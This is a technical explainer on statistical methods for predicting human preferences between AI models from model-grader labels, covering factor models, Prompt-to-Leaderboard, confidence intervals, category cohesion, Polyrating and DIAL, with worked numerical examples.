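The two-factor example shows what stage 2 does. Suppose stage 1 has found the abilities of models A and B and the demands of four prompts. On each factor, A's lead is A's ability minus B's, multiplied by the prompt's demand. Ten people vote on each of the first two prompts, with no ties, and nobody votes on the other two.

| | Demands | A's lead on factor 1 | A's lead on factor 2 | Votes for A |
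|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 7 of 10 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 4 of 10 |
| Prompt 3 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | none |
| Prompt 4 | 2.0 and 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.16 | none |

Seven wins out of ten correspond to log-odds of 0.85, and four out of ten to −0.41. If the cutoff is zero, the human weights w1 and w2 should satisfy

0.9 w1 − 0.4 w2 = 0.85

0.3 w1 − 1.2 w2 = −0.41.

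The solution is w1 = 1.23 and w2 = 0.64, close to the example's starting weights of 1.0 and 0.6. With more prompts than weights, no solution would match every vote share, and the regression would find the closest fit. On prompt 3, A's overall lead is then 0.6 × 1.23 − 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.23 (0.22 with unrounded weights), so people should choose A about 56% of the time.

| Weights on the two factors | A's chance on prompt 3 | A's chance on prompt 4 |
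|---|---|---|
| The grader's: 0.3 and 1.2 | 31% | 54% |
| Fitted to the 20 human votes: 1.23 and 0.64 | 56% | 80% |
| Fitted after two votes on prompt 2 switch from A to B: 1.64 and 1.56 | 43% | 85% |

The grader strongly favours B on prompt 3, but twenty human votes on other prompts are enough to make A the slight favourite. The same weights would also give predictions for any other pair of models in the table.

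The last row shows how uncertain those predictions are. If A had won only two of the ten votes on prompt 2, the weight on factor 2 would more than double, and B would again be the favourite on prompt 3. Prompt 4 depends mostly on factor 1, where A is well ahead, so its prediction would barely change. Human votes on prompts with different mixes of demands are the most useful, because they show which factor people are responding to. If the first two prompts had the same mix of demands, the 20 votes would have determined only one combination of the two weights.

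### What freezing costs

Once the representations are frozen, human ratings can't make the scores reflect a quality that people value but no grader registers. Gecko's graders almost entirely leave out one such quality, beauty. Of the four comparison personas, one is told to ignore artistic quality, another to set aside style preferences, and a third to disregard which image is prettier. This suits Gecko, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, but it would be a problem for an evaluator who reused the labels to predict which image people would rather hang on a wall. If two images matched the prompt equally well and no grader preferred either, they would have the same values on all ten factors, so their predicted scores would be equal however many human ratings were used to set the weights. The weights could still reflect some of people's taste where beauty correlates with something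 a grader does register, such as realistic lighting.

One remedy is to use more varied graders, if the evaluator can guess what is missing. Another is to let the human ratings change the representations.

### An optional third stage

Maia Polo and colleagues call this third stage fine-tuning. It starts from the results of the first two and adjusts all the numbers, including the models' abilities and the prompts' demands, to fit the human ratings. That brings back the problem of too many unknowns, so the procedure takes small steps and stops early. The evaluator sets aside some human ratings, checks the predictions against them during fitting, and stops when the predictions no longer improve. This leaves fewer ratings for the fitting itself.

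The benefit depends on how many ratings each prompt has. Gecko's full data has about 18 human comparisons per prompt, or three for each pair of models, which is enough to correct a prompt's demands where the grader labels are wrong. BigGen Bench has four ratings per prompt, one for each model. The Arena data has one vote per prompt, and a single win, loss or tie is very little evidence for adjusting ten demands. A prompt with no human ratings gets no direct correction, so its predictions change only through the models' abilities and the human weights, which all prompts share.

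As this would suggest, fine-tuning helped most on Gecko. Maia Polo and colleagues found that it rarely made predictions worse. They recommend it when human ratings cover a fair share of the prompts and the evaluator mainly wants accurate predictions. They advise against it when there are very few ratings per prompt or when the evaluator needs valid margins of error.

The standard margins of error account for uncertainty in the human weights but treat the representations as known. This is a reasonable approximation when the representations are learned from hundreds of thousands of grader labels and then frozen. After fine-tuning on the human ratings, the representations also depend on which ratings were sampled, and the standard formula leaves out that variation. The formula also assumes that the fitted parameters minimise the loss, but early stopping ends training before they do.

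*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. It adds a layer to a frozen grader and fits that layer so that the grader's outputs follow the distribution of human judgments. Adjusting only the grader's output was competitive when there were few human labels, while learned representations gained more from additional labels. The comparison covers only three settings, and the paper calls it preliminary.

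### Representations from the text of the prompt

The factor model places two prompts close together if graders responded to the models' outputs in similar ways, even if one prompt is about tax and the other about gardening. It never uses the prompts' wording. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (Frick et al., 2025) instead uses the text of the prompt and no graders.

Frick and colleagues train a language model on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Given a prompt, it returns each evaluated model's Bradley–Terry strength for that prompt alone. Suppose it returns 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B on a request for an SQL query. The predicted chance that A wins is then 69%. If it returns 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B on a request for a limerick, the chance is 35%. Training adjusts the language model until these predicted chances fit the votes as well as possible. The language model treats similar texts similarly, so a vote on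 one SQL question also affects the predictions for other SQL questions, and an evaluator can get a leaderboard for a prompt that has no votes.

This approach needs a large supply of human votes, because the language model has no other way to learn which evaluated models do well on which texts. Frick and colleagues report that its prompt-specific predictions improve with scale along a power law, as language models themselves do. That favours anyone who runs a large voting site. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a newer system that sends each prompt to the most capable model for it and draws on more than 5 million votes. An evaluator with 400 human ratings could not train a system like that from scratch, but could borrow a language model already trained on Arena's votes. Maia Polo and colleagues did this for their Arena comparison, taking starting values for the prompts' demands from a published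 Prompt-to-Leaderboard model and fitting the remaining numbers to human votes. The factor model with graders still predicted held-out votes better.

The two methods also need different things when a new prompt arrives.

| | Factor model with graders | Prompt-to-Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt's representation | Grader labels on the models' outputs | The prompt's text |
| Human data for the initial fit | Can be a few hundred ratings | A large collection of votes |
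| New outputs from the evaluated models | Yes | No |
| New grader labels | Yes | No |
| New human ratings | No | No |

With Gecko's setup, a new prompt would need four images, a checklist from each of the four single-output graders, and up to 320 labels (128 single-output ratings and 192 comparisons). The evaluator could then keep the abilities and all the rater weights fixed and fit only the new prompt's ten demands. Prompt-to-Leaderboard needs one run of its language model on the prompt.

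Prompt-to-Leaderboard can therefore choose a model before any of them has answered. Frick and colleagues built a router that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted result, and in January 2025 it took first place on Chatbot Arena. The factor model can't do this for a new prompt, because its graders need outputs to grade. But Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses only the prompt, so it can't detect when a model that usually writes good SQL gets one particular query wrong, while a grader that reads the answer might detect the error.

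## Scores for prompts and categories, and their margins of error

After both stages of fitting, an evaluator can calculate a human score for any model on any prompt in the table, and calculate that score's margin of error from the uncertainty in the human weights.

### One prompt, two models

For each factor r from 1 to R, let v(r) be a model's ability multiplied by a prompt's demand. The model's score on that prompt is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the fitted human weight on its factor. The difference between two models' scores is the same weighted sum, with v(r) equal to one model's value minus the other's.

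In the example with 20 votes, v for A's lead over B on prompt 3 was (0.6, −0.8), and the fitted weights gave A a lead of 0.22. A different set of 20 voters would have produced different weights and so a different lead.

When the number of human ratings, m, is large, the fitted weights vary around the true ones in a roughly normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ/m. The evaluator estimates Σ from the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from their best values, the ratings determine the weights well and the entries of Σ are small. Maia Polo and colleagues use this to get a 95% interval for any score or difference:

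score ± 1.96 √(vᵀΣv / m).

With two factors, vᵀΣv equals v(1)² Σ(1,1) + 2 v(1) v(2) Σ(1,2) + v(2)² Σ(2,2). For the 20 votes, if we treat the cutoff as known, Σ(1,1) is 16.3, Σ(2,2) is 8.3 and Σ(1,2) is 7.0. On prompt 3, vᵀΣv is 0.36 × 16.3 − 0.96 × 7.0 + 0.64 × 8.3 = 4.46. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.47, so the margin is ±0.93.

Ten times as many ratings of the same kind give the total loss ten times the curvature. This divides the variance of the weights by 10 and every margin of error by √10, or about 3.2.

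| Human votes on prompts 1 and 2 | A's lead on prompt 3 | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 ± 0.93 | 33% to 76% |
| 200 | 0.22 ± 0.29 | 48% to 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 53% to 58% |

The table assumes that the vote shares stay the same. To plan a study, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, then using the square-root rule to work out how many ratings would make its margins narrow enough. Here, a margin of ±0.2 would take about 430 votes, or 20 × (0.93/0.2)².

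The margin of error also depends on the prompt. A's lead on prompt 4 is 1.37 ± 2.01 with the same 20 votes. That prompt relies heavily on factor 1, where A is 1.2 ahead, and the 1.2 multiplies any error in the weight. A prompt that separates two models widely on some factor therefore tends to have both a large estimated lead and a large margin.

To compare two models, an evaluator should calculate the interval for the difference between their scores rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap. On prompt 3, A's score has a margin of ±1.93 and B's has a margin of ±1.78, but the margin on the difference is only ±0.93. Both scores use the same human weights, so an error in a weight usually moves them in the same direction and partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

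### Reading many scores at once

A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, about 50 intervals will be wrong, and the evaluator can't tell which ones. Someone who looks for the largest leads will also tend to pick prompts where chance exaggerated the lead.

Maia Polo and colleagues therefore widen the intervals until all of them hold at once with a probability of about 95%. They replace 1.96 with a larger number, c, which they estimate by simulation. In terms of the human weights, the calculation amounts to this:

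1. Draw random errors for the ten weights from a normal distribution with covariance Σ/m.
2. Work out the resulting error in every score, and divide each by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of these, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat many times, and set c to the value that 95% of the recorded numbers fall below.

If the errors in 1,000 scores were unrelated, c would be 4.05. But the scores share the same weights, so their errors are related and c can be smaller. With ten weights, c can't exceed 4.28, however many prompts the evaluator adds. At c = 4, the evaluator needs about four times as many human ratings to match the width of an ordinary 95% interval.

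Li and colleagues show in *Low Rank for Rank* that simultaneous intervals for the gaps between models can also provide margins of error for ranks. Suppose the intervals put two of ten models clearly above model A and five clearly below it. A's rank is then between 3 and 5, so A is in the top five and not in the top two, but the intervals don't settle whether it is in the top three. Li and colleagues report "yes", "no" and "unresolved" as separate verdicts, so a reader can distinguish "not in the top three" from "not enough votes to know".

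### A score for a category

Maia Polo and colleagues score a category with the reference composite, a method from educational testing, rather than the simple average of its prompts' scores. A prompt that asks for five cats in the style of Rembrandt tests painting style as well as counting. The reference composite is meant to keep what the prompts in a category have in common and discard the rest.

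Each prompt's demands define a point in a space with one axis per factor. The method finds the line through the origin that passes closest to the category's points, measured by the sum of squared distances. The direction of that line, scaled to length 1, replaces a single prompt's demands in the score formula, and the interval formula stays the same. (In matrix terms, it is the leading eigenvector of the sum of αα^T over the category's prompts, where α is the column of a prompt's demands.)

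Cohesion is the share of the points' total squared length that lies along this line, which equals the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If every prompt requires the same mix of skills, cohesion is 100%. Here are two invented categories of three prompts each, with the same abilities for models A and B as before and human weights of 1.0 and 0.6.

| | Category X | Category Y |
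|---|---|---|
| Demands | (1.5, 0.5), (1.2, 0.3), (2.0, 0.8) | (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (1.0, −1.0) |
| Main direction | (0.94, 0.33) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Cohesion | 99.7% | 57% |
| A's lead on each prompt | 0.66, 0.58, 0.82 | 0.66, −0.42, 1.08 |
| A's lead in the category score | 0.41 | 0.08 |

In category X, the category score describes all three prompts reasonably well. In category Y, the third prompt is at right angles to the main direction, so it has no effect on the score. A's largest lead is on that prompt, but the two models' category scores are almost equal.

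Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the sizes of leads can't be compared across categories, because every main direction has length 1. If A leads by 0.41 in one category and 0.08 in another, A isn't necessarily further ahead in the first. Reversing a main direction leaves the distances unchanged but reverses the ranking, so the evaluator has to choose the sign that agrees with the prompts. Cohesion depends only on the prompts' demands, which come from grader labels, so a category can look incoherent because its prompts differ on a factor to which people give no weight.

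Maia Polo and colleagues ranked the categories in Gecko and BigGen Bench by cohesion. To check that the results weren't due to chance, they shuffled the prompts among the categories and compared the cohesion of the real groups with that of the shuffled ones. A low p-value means that random groups seldom matched the real one. These are the Gecko categories they tested:

| Most cohesive | Prompts | p-value | Least cohesive | Prompts | p-value |
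|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional language | 10 | <0.001 | Landmarks | 100 | 0.194 |
| Actions | 8 | 0.001 | Numerical text | 32 | 0.585 |
| Objects of the same size | 6 | 0.063 | Negation | 19 | 0.824 |
| Additive counting | 11 | 0.001 | Style and medium | 22 | 0.603 |
| Abstract colour | 8 | 0.028 | Spatial relations | 28 | 0.416 |

The cohesive categories have 6 to 11 prompts, and the others have 19 to 100. This is partly because small groups tend to have higher cohesion by arithmetic alone. Two prompts with nothing in common still have a cohesion of at least 50%, while 100 such prompts spread over ten factors could have a cohesion close to 10%. The shuffling test accounts for group size, and in that test "same size", the smallest category, narrowly misses significance at the usual 0.05 level.

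Size is only part of the explanation. All ten categories tested in BigGen Bench have ten prompts each, but the five most cohesive, which include "multi-step" and "interplanetary diplomacy", have p-values of 0.001 or less, while the five least cohesive, which include "honesty" and "web browsing", have p-values above 0.7. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest splitting large, generic categories into more cohesive parts. An evaluator who has to keep a category like landmarks whole would do better to look at the scores of its individual prompts.

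### Findings from a tenth of the human ratings

Maia Polo and colleagues used 10% of the human ratings for their category rankings, or about 1,800 votes on Gecko, with simultaneous 95% intervals. The 11 additive-counting prompts would have about 20 of those votes, or about three for each of the six pairs of image models. That is far too few to rank the models directly, but the factor model uses all 1,800 votes.

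The data didn't show a clear difference between the image generators Imagen and SDXL on compositional language, but Imagen was significantly worse on additive counting.

When Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the analysis with all the human ratings, the intervals narrowed and the order of the models stayed the same on Gecko and roughly the same on BigGen Bench. This suggests that a tenth of the ratings was enough to estimate the human weights. The agreement is weaker evidence that the rankings are correct, because both analyses use the same frozen representations and would share any error in them. A ranking based only on people's votes within the category would be a better check.

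The prompt-level results show the same pattern. With 10% of the ratings, many of the prompts on which Imagen significantly beat Muse, another image generator, involved rendering text. A substantial share of the prompts on which Muse did better involved counting objects. An average for text rendering would have hidden exceptions such as a few text prompts on which Muse had a large lead.

On BigGen Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a significant lead over LLaMA 2 13B on many prompts, a large proportion of them about reasoning. LLaMA had an advantage on very few. On many instruction-following and safety prompts, neither model had a significant lead.

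Researchers can also relate prompt-level scores to other properties of the prompts, such as length. Maia Polo and colleagues compared the Gecko prompts on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked first with those on which it ranked last, and found that the model did relatively better on short prompts. They used all the human ratings and the optional fine-tuning stage, so the standard intervals don't apply.

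These are all old models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA 2 were superseded long ago. The results are useful as tests of the method but not for choosing a model now.

### Could Llama replace Gemini on a third of prompts?

The Arena comparison is between two newer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both have successors. Maia Polo and colleagues used all of the nearly 5,000 human votes, one per prompt. Llama was significantly better on about 8% of prompts. On about 24%, the interval for the difference included zero, which they count as a tie. They conclude that Llama could replace Gemini in about 32% of cases with no loss in performance.

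The 24% doesn't support that conclusion. If Llama's estimated difference from Gemini on a prompt is −0.5 ± 0.6, the interval runs from −1.1 to 0.1 and includes zero, so the prompt counts as a tie. But the best estimate is that Gemini would win about 62% of the votes that aren't ties, and the data are compatible with 75%. If the evaluator threw away nine tenths of the human ratings, the intervals would become about 3.2 times wider and more prompts would count as ties, so worse data would seem to justify replacing Gemini more often.

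These prompts are unresolved in the terms of *Low Rank for Rank*. To claim that nothing is lost, the evaluator would have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, such as a lead of 0.2 for Gemini (a 55% win rate). The evaluator would then count only the prompts where the whole interval for Llama's difference lies above −0.2. The 8% would pass, as would any other prompt with a narrow enough interval close to zero. Maia Polo and colleagues don't report how many such prompts there are.

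The result for the 8% is firmer, because the intervals there lie entirely above zero. But even these results are predictions, since each Arena prompt comes with answers from only the two models in its match. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, so if the matches were evenly spread, both Llama and Gemini would have answered about 2% of the prompts, and neither would have answered 62%. For most prompts, the comparison combines the two models' general abilities with the prompt's demands, as inferred from the graders' judgments of other models' answers. It can suggest that Llama should do well on that kind of prompt, but it can't show whether Llama would make a mistake on that particular one.

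It would also be hard to know when to switch. Maia Polo and colleagues tried to explain the gap between the two models using the dataset's tags, such as creativity, mathematics and code. Gemini's expected lead was smaller for code and for specific, well-defined requests, and larger for requests requiring domain knowledge. Together, the tags explained only 1.1% of the variation. Even a prompt with every tag that reduces Gemini's lead, and none that increases it, would have an expected lead of about 0.33 for Gemini.

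### Errors that the intervals leave out

Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that, because the formula ignores first-stage error, the intervals can be too narrow when grader labels are limited.

A large total number of grader labels doesn't guarantee precise estimates of each prompt's demands, because only labels on a prompt's own outputs provide direct evidence of them. In BigGen Bench, 15 graders rate four outputs per prompt once each, so the first stage has to estimate a prompt's ten demands from 60 labels. Estimates of a model's abilities have much less room for error, because they draw on every label the model's outputs receive, which amounts to thousands. Category scores should suffer less than prompt scores, since errors in the demands of ten prompts partly average out.

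*Inference for Two-Stage Extremum Estimators* (2024) separates the error of a two-stage estimate into the variance that would remain if the first-stage results were exact and the sampling error of the first stage. The factor model's intervals include only the first part, so they omit more error when the first stage is less precise. *Network regression and supervised centrality estimation* (2021) finds a similar problem in linear regression on estimated network positions. Intervals that treat those positions as exact are generally invalid, but the problem is typically small when the first stage is accurate. In practice, the intervals can even be too wide, because errors in the positions inflate the estimate of the remaining noise. An ordered logit has no separate noise level to estimate, so the factor model's intervals may not be widened in this way.

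First-stage errors can also bias the weights. If a regression uses noisy measurements of an input, the noise hides some of the relationship and the estimated slope is too small. With one input in a linear regression, noise with a quarter of the variance of the true values would shrink the slope to 80% of its proper size. In simulations with a true slope of 0.6, *Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models* (2026) found that all three of the simple methods that plugged in estimated scores gave slopes that were too small. More human ratings would narrow the interval around the wrong value without correcting the bias.

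Freezing some results from a first stage doesn't always cause this bias. In *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, Kuha and Bakk (2023) freeze only the parameters that connect hidden traits to observed answers. Their second step still treats each person's trait as unknown and averages over its possible values. This approach performed well in their simulations. The factor model also freezes the estimated positions of the models and prompts, which is closer to what Kuha and Bakk call naive three-step estimation, a method that suffers from measurement-error bias. An evaluator could measure the problem by resampling the grader labels, repeating both stages, and seeing how much the scores change.

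The second omission is the possibility that the factor model is wrong. In the two-factor example, suppose that people prefer B on prompt 3 by 0.3, for a reason specific to that prompt. The 2,000 votes on prompts 1 and 2 would still give A a lead of 0.22 ± 0.09. More votes on those prompts would narrow the interval without moving it towards the true value, and only votes on prompt 3 could reveal the error.

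Such quirks also affect the human weights. The formula treats each human rating as independent evidence. But with all of Gecko's ratings, each prompt has about 18 votes, and any quirk of the prompt pushes several of them in the same direction. The weights are therefore less certain than they would be with 18,000 independent votes.

### Intervals from human votes alone

In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li and colleagues develop intervals that do include the uncertainty in the low-rank representation. They don't use model graders, only human votes between models, grouped by category. They use the same votes to estimate the table of scores by model and category and to measure its error.

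They want to estimate any smooth summary of that table, such as the gap between two models in mathematics or the chance that one beats the other. They derive the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have, given a low-rank table and an uneven supply of votes. A vote gives more information when the match is close. If the stronger model wins with probability p, the information is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match that one side wins 90% of the time, so it takes nearly three votes on the second match to give as much information as one vote on the first.

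A low-rank fit has errors of its own, so simply reading the target off the fitted table can give a biased answer. Li and colleagues add what statisticians call a one-step correction:

corrected estimate = first estimate + average of [(vote − predicted chance) × relevance].

A vote is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The method splits the votes into several groups, fits the table without one group, and calculates the correction from that group. It repeats this for every group and averages the results. If the table predicts that Gemini will beat Claude in 60% of mathematics votes but Gemini wins 65% of the held-out ones, the correction raises the estimate. The relevance number measures how much each vote bears on the target. Votes from other categories can count too, because the low-rank structure connects the categories.

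Calculating the relevance numbers involves inverting a large matrix, which can become unstable when some matches are close and others are lopsided. Li and colleagues avoid this inversion with score whitening, which puts all matches on the same scale by dividing each vote's surprise (vote minus predicted chance) by p(1 − p). Whitening increases the variance because it amplifies the least informative votes. To correct for uneven sampling, Li and colleagues also give more weight to votes from rarely sampled matches.

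They tested both versions, with and without whitening, on simulated votes for 200 models in 200 categories, generated from a table with exactly five factors. With 60,000 votes, the 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value 94% of the time for both versions, and standard errors were about 28% larger with whitening. The intervals for the chance that one model beats another contained the true value less often, 89% of the time without whitening and 91% with it.

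The real data were 81,150 Arena votes on 30 models in ten categories. The largest category had 7.1 times as many votes as the smallest. Li and colleagues used three factors, which explained about 95% of the variation in a table they had fitted without any low-rank assumption. They drew 500 samples, each with 20% of the votes, and used each sample to estimate the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 in mathematics. That chance is 65% in the full data.

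| Method | Typical standard error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Bradley–Terry model for each category | 6.1 points | 95.4% |
| Low-rank, one-step correction | 5.2 points | 95.4% |
| Low-rank, with score whitening | 17.0 points | 98.6% |

Whitening solves a theoretical problem, but its intervals here were almost three times as wide as those of the plain category-by-category method. The unwhitened version was the most precise, and its advantage grew as votes became scarcer. Averaged over four targets, the separate models' estimates varied 1.24 times as much as the low-rank ones with 20% of the votes, and 1.47 times as much with 10%. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of votes, a factor of 1.47 is equivalent to slightly more than doubling the votes. With 2% of the votes (1,623), the separate models were highly unstable, while the low-rank intervals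 still had 91.5% coverage.

The coverage figures measure agreement with the full Arena data, which are only a sample. The full data also include the votes used for each estimate, so the error of an estimate from 20% of the votes looks about 11% smaller than it would against the true value.

Li and colleagues' theory requires the number of votes to be much larger than either dimension of the table. This condition is easy to meet with 30 models and ten categories. If each prompt had its own row, a table of Maia Polo and colleagues' Arena data would have as many rows as votes, and the condition would fail. Representations of single prompts therefore have to come from a source other than human votes, and the factor model gets them from graders.

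## Fitting grader and human comparisons together

In the two-stage fit, human ratings determine how much each factor counts but can't change the frozen representations. The alternative is to fit grader labels and human ratings together, so that both shape the scores, with a weight that sets how much the graders count. Polyrating and DIAL do this with side-by-side comparisons, and they score models overall or by category rather than on single prompts.

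### Polyrating: a rating plus an offset

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *Polyrating*, start from the Bradley–Terry model and split each model's strength into parts. When a person votes, model i has the rating base(i). When a grader votes, model i has the rating

base(i) + offset(i) + an adjustment for the length of its answer.

The offset is how much higher the grader rates the model than people do. Dekoninck and colleagues discourage large offsets by adding a penalty of offset(i)²/(2σ²) to the loss for each model, which in Bayesian terms is a normal prior with standard deviation σ. Without any constraint, the offsets would absorb everything in the grader votes, and those votes would provide no information about what people prefer. Fixing every offset at zero would make a grader vote count as much as a human one. The fit relies heavily on the graders when σ is small and nearly ignores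 them when it is large.

Suppose a huge number of grader votes put A ahead of B by 1.0, while a few human votes put A ahead by 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3. With σ = 0.2, the joint fit gives A a lead of about 0.72. With ten times as many human votes and the same human lead of 0.4, the joint estimate falls to 0.46. Because each model has its own offset, enough human votes can completely override the grader votes.

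The evaluator can also turn benchmark scores into comparisons and use them in the same formula in place of grader votes. Each benchmark question becomes a match between two models, which a model wins if it answers correctly and its opponent doesn't. Any other question is a draw, worth half a point to each. Model i's win rate against model j is then (1 + accuracy(i) − accuracy(j)) / 2, so accuracies of 70% and 50% give a win rate of 60%. Some benchmarks spread models out more than others, so Dekoninck and colleagues multiply the win rates by a constant W, which they choose to predict the human training votes as well as possible. As printed, their formula gives two equally accurate models a win rate of W/2 against each other, which is 50% only when W is 1.

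### Where Polyrating's savings come from

The conference abstract reports savings in human evaluation of up to 41% for new models and up to 77% for new tasks, and credits them to existing benchmark scores. A revised preprint raises the 41% to 59%. The experiments in the preprint used several kinds of extra data:

| Data added to 10,000 human votes | Saving | Human votes needed without it |
|---|---|---|
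| Grader comparisons from WildBench | 41% | 17,000 |
| Scores on the benchmark MixEval-Hard | 59% | 24,000 |
| Human votes on other tasks, to rate models on code | 40% | 17,000 |
| Human votes on other tasks, to rate models on Chinese prompts | 60% | 25,000 |
| Human votes on other tasks, to rate models on hard prompts | 77% | 43,000 |

The 77% saving comes from the rest of a collection of more than a million Chatbot Arena votes, not from graders or benchmarks, so only an evaluator who already has such an archive can achieve it. The last column also shows how large these studies are. Dekoninck and colleagues measured every saving at 10,000 human votes, 25 times the budget of 400 in the four-model example, although their votes cover more than 100 models.

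"New models" describes the first two rows only loosely, because those experiments vary the number of human votes for the whole leaderboard and don't add a new model to it. A separate experiment does handle new models, by penalising large differences between successive versions of a model, and it saved 39%.

Polyrating can also help with rare combinations of categories. Arena has many votes on questions in Chinese and many on coding questions, but few on coding questions in Chinese. Dekoninck and colleagues gave each model a base rating, an adjustment for Chinese, another for code, and a third for the combination. With hardly any votes on the combination, this method predicted votes almost as well as a separate fit that used the largest number of votes they tried.

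The penalties also set a sensible overall level for each task's ratings. A separate leaderboard for Chinese prompts needs a convention to fix that level, and Arena's was to give one model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same rating on every task. Because Mixtral is weak in Chinese, 94 of 114 models appeared to gain on Chinese prompts. With Polyrating, 47 models gained, and the 13 models that gained most were all from Chinese developers.

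Dekoninck and colleagues measured biases including a preference for an output because of its position. This preference was worth about 3 rating points with human voters and 38 with graders. For comparison, the top two models on their leaderboard were 11 points apart.

### Removing the order effect

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each grader its own order effect, b. If s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of A and B as that grader sees them, the log-odds that it prefers A are

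- s(A) − s(B) + b when A comes first
- s(A) − s(B) − b when A comes second.

For a grader that can't declare ties, the order effect serves the same purpose as the factor model's cutoff. If a grader picks A 80% of the time when A comes first (log-odds of 1.39) and 55% when A comes second (0.20), A's real lead is the average of the two log-odds, 0.79, and the order effect is half their difference, 0.59. Without the order effect, the grader would pick A 69% of the time.

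If the evaluator had always put A first, the 80% could have come from a lead of 1.39 with no order effect, no lead with an order effect of 1.39, or anything in between. More labels in the same order wouldn't have separated the two effects. Showing the pair in both orders gives two equations for the two unknowns.

An evaluator can sometimes estimate b, the grader's bias towards the first output, without swapping the order of each pair. Suppose the grader sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The models' leads over one another cancel, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. Unlike swapping, this method depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that leads add up. It also fails if the evaluator compares every model with a single baseline and always puts the baseline first, because the comparisons then form no circle and a strong baseline looks the same as a grader that favours the first output.

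A simpler remedy is to average the two win rates, which gives 67.5% in the example. Cai and colleagues show that averaging never changes which of two models is ahead, but it always pulls the win rate towards 50%. It also distorts close and lopsided matches by different amounts, so the averaged rates usually don't fit any single set of model strengths. The distortion is small when the order effect is small.

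### Agreement and disagreement among graders

The next step splits the graders' corrected scores into a shared direction and a few directions of disagreement. A direction here is a list with one number for each evaluated model. In this invented example, two graders score four models:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Grader 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
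| Shared direction | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Disagreement | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| People, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Grader 1's scores are the shared direction plus the disagreement, and grader 2's are the shared direction minus the disagreement. With more than two graders, each has its own weight on the shared direction and on each disagreement. A maximum-likelihood fit to all the grader comparisons estimates the directions.

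DIAL then models the human scores as a weighted sum of the same directions, so it needs human votes only to estimate the weights. In the last row of the table, people lean towards grader 2's side of the disagreement. The evaluator can use all the directions or only the shared one, and d is the number used. The method is similar to the factor model of Maia Polo and colleagues with all the prompts merged into one, so it cannot give scores for individual prompts.

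The directions also can't represent some opinions. In the example, B's lead over C is always a third of A's lead over D, whatever the two weights are. If people think A is far better than D but see no difference between B and C, no weights can fit both opinions. The misfit is the gap between what people think and the closest match the directions allow.

### Choosing how much the graders count

DIAL minimises

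average loss on human comparisons + λ × average loss on grader comparisons.

With λ = 0, the graders don't affect the human scores, which come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the human votes. As λ grows without limit, the graders alone determine the directions and the human votes determine only the weights, which is the two-stage fit. At intermediate values, human votes can also change the directions. This is close to the optional fine-tuning stage of Maia Polo and colleagues, but it uses λ instead of early stopping and keeps the grader labels in the loss throughout.

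Cai and colleagues choose λ by leave-one-out error on the human comparisons. Computing this error directly would require removing one human vote, refitting with all the grader labels and the other human votes, and measuring how well the result predicts the missing vote, then repeating this for every human vote and every candidate λ. To avoid so many refits, they approximate the error by adding a penalty for flexibility to the ordinary human loss, and they prove that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m².

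The candidate values of λ are zero, infinity and seven values in between. Those seven are multiples, from 0.01 to 10, of the λ that gives a grader comparison the same weight as a human one. Equal weighting would be most efficient if the statistical model were exactly right. The real data had hundreds of grader judgments for each human vote, and the joint fit was practically the same as the two-stage fit unless a grader judgment counted for less than a tenth of a human vote.

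Margins of error from the joint fit include the sampling error in the grader labels, which the factor model's intervals leave out. These margins hold for a fixed λ, and Cai and colleagues leave open how choosing λ from the same data affects them. In simulations where graders repeated their mistakes on particular pairs, 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time when they treated all of a grader's judgments on the same pair as related. Intervals that treated those judgments as independent became too narrow as the number of grader labels grew.

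### When graders help and when they hurt

Cai and colleagues prove how the benefit of graders depends on the number of human votes. They measure error as excess loss, meaning how much worse the fitted scores predict a new human vote than the true human scores would. With N models, m human votes and d directions that are known exactly, the expected error is roughly

- human votes alone: (N − 1) / (2m)
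- human votes with grader directions: d / (2m) + misfit.

Each number estimated from the human votes adds a penalty of 1/(2m). Using human votes alone requires estimating N − 1 numbers, because only the differences between the N strengths matter.

With 20 models, three directions and 200 human votes, the error from human votes alone is 19/400 = 0.0475. With graders, it is 3/400 = 0.0075 plus the misfit, so the graders help only if the misfit is below 0.04. For evenly matched models, a misfit of 0.04 means win rates are off by about 14 percentage points, so even a rough set of directions is worth using with this many votes.

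| Human votes | Error, human votes alone | Error with graders, before misfit | Largest misfit at which graders help | Equivalent error in win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0475 | 0.0075 | 0.04 | 14 points |
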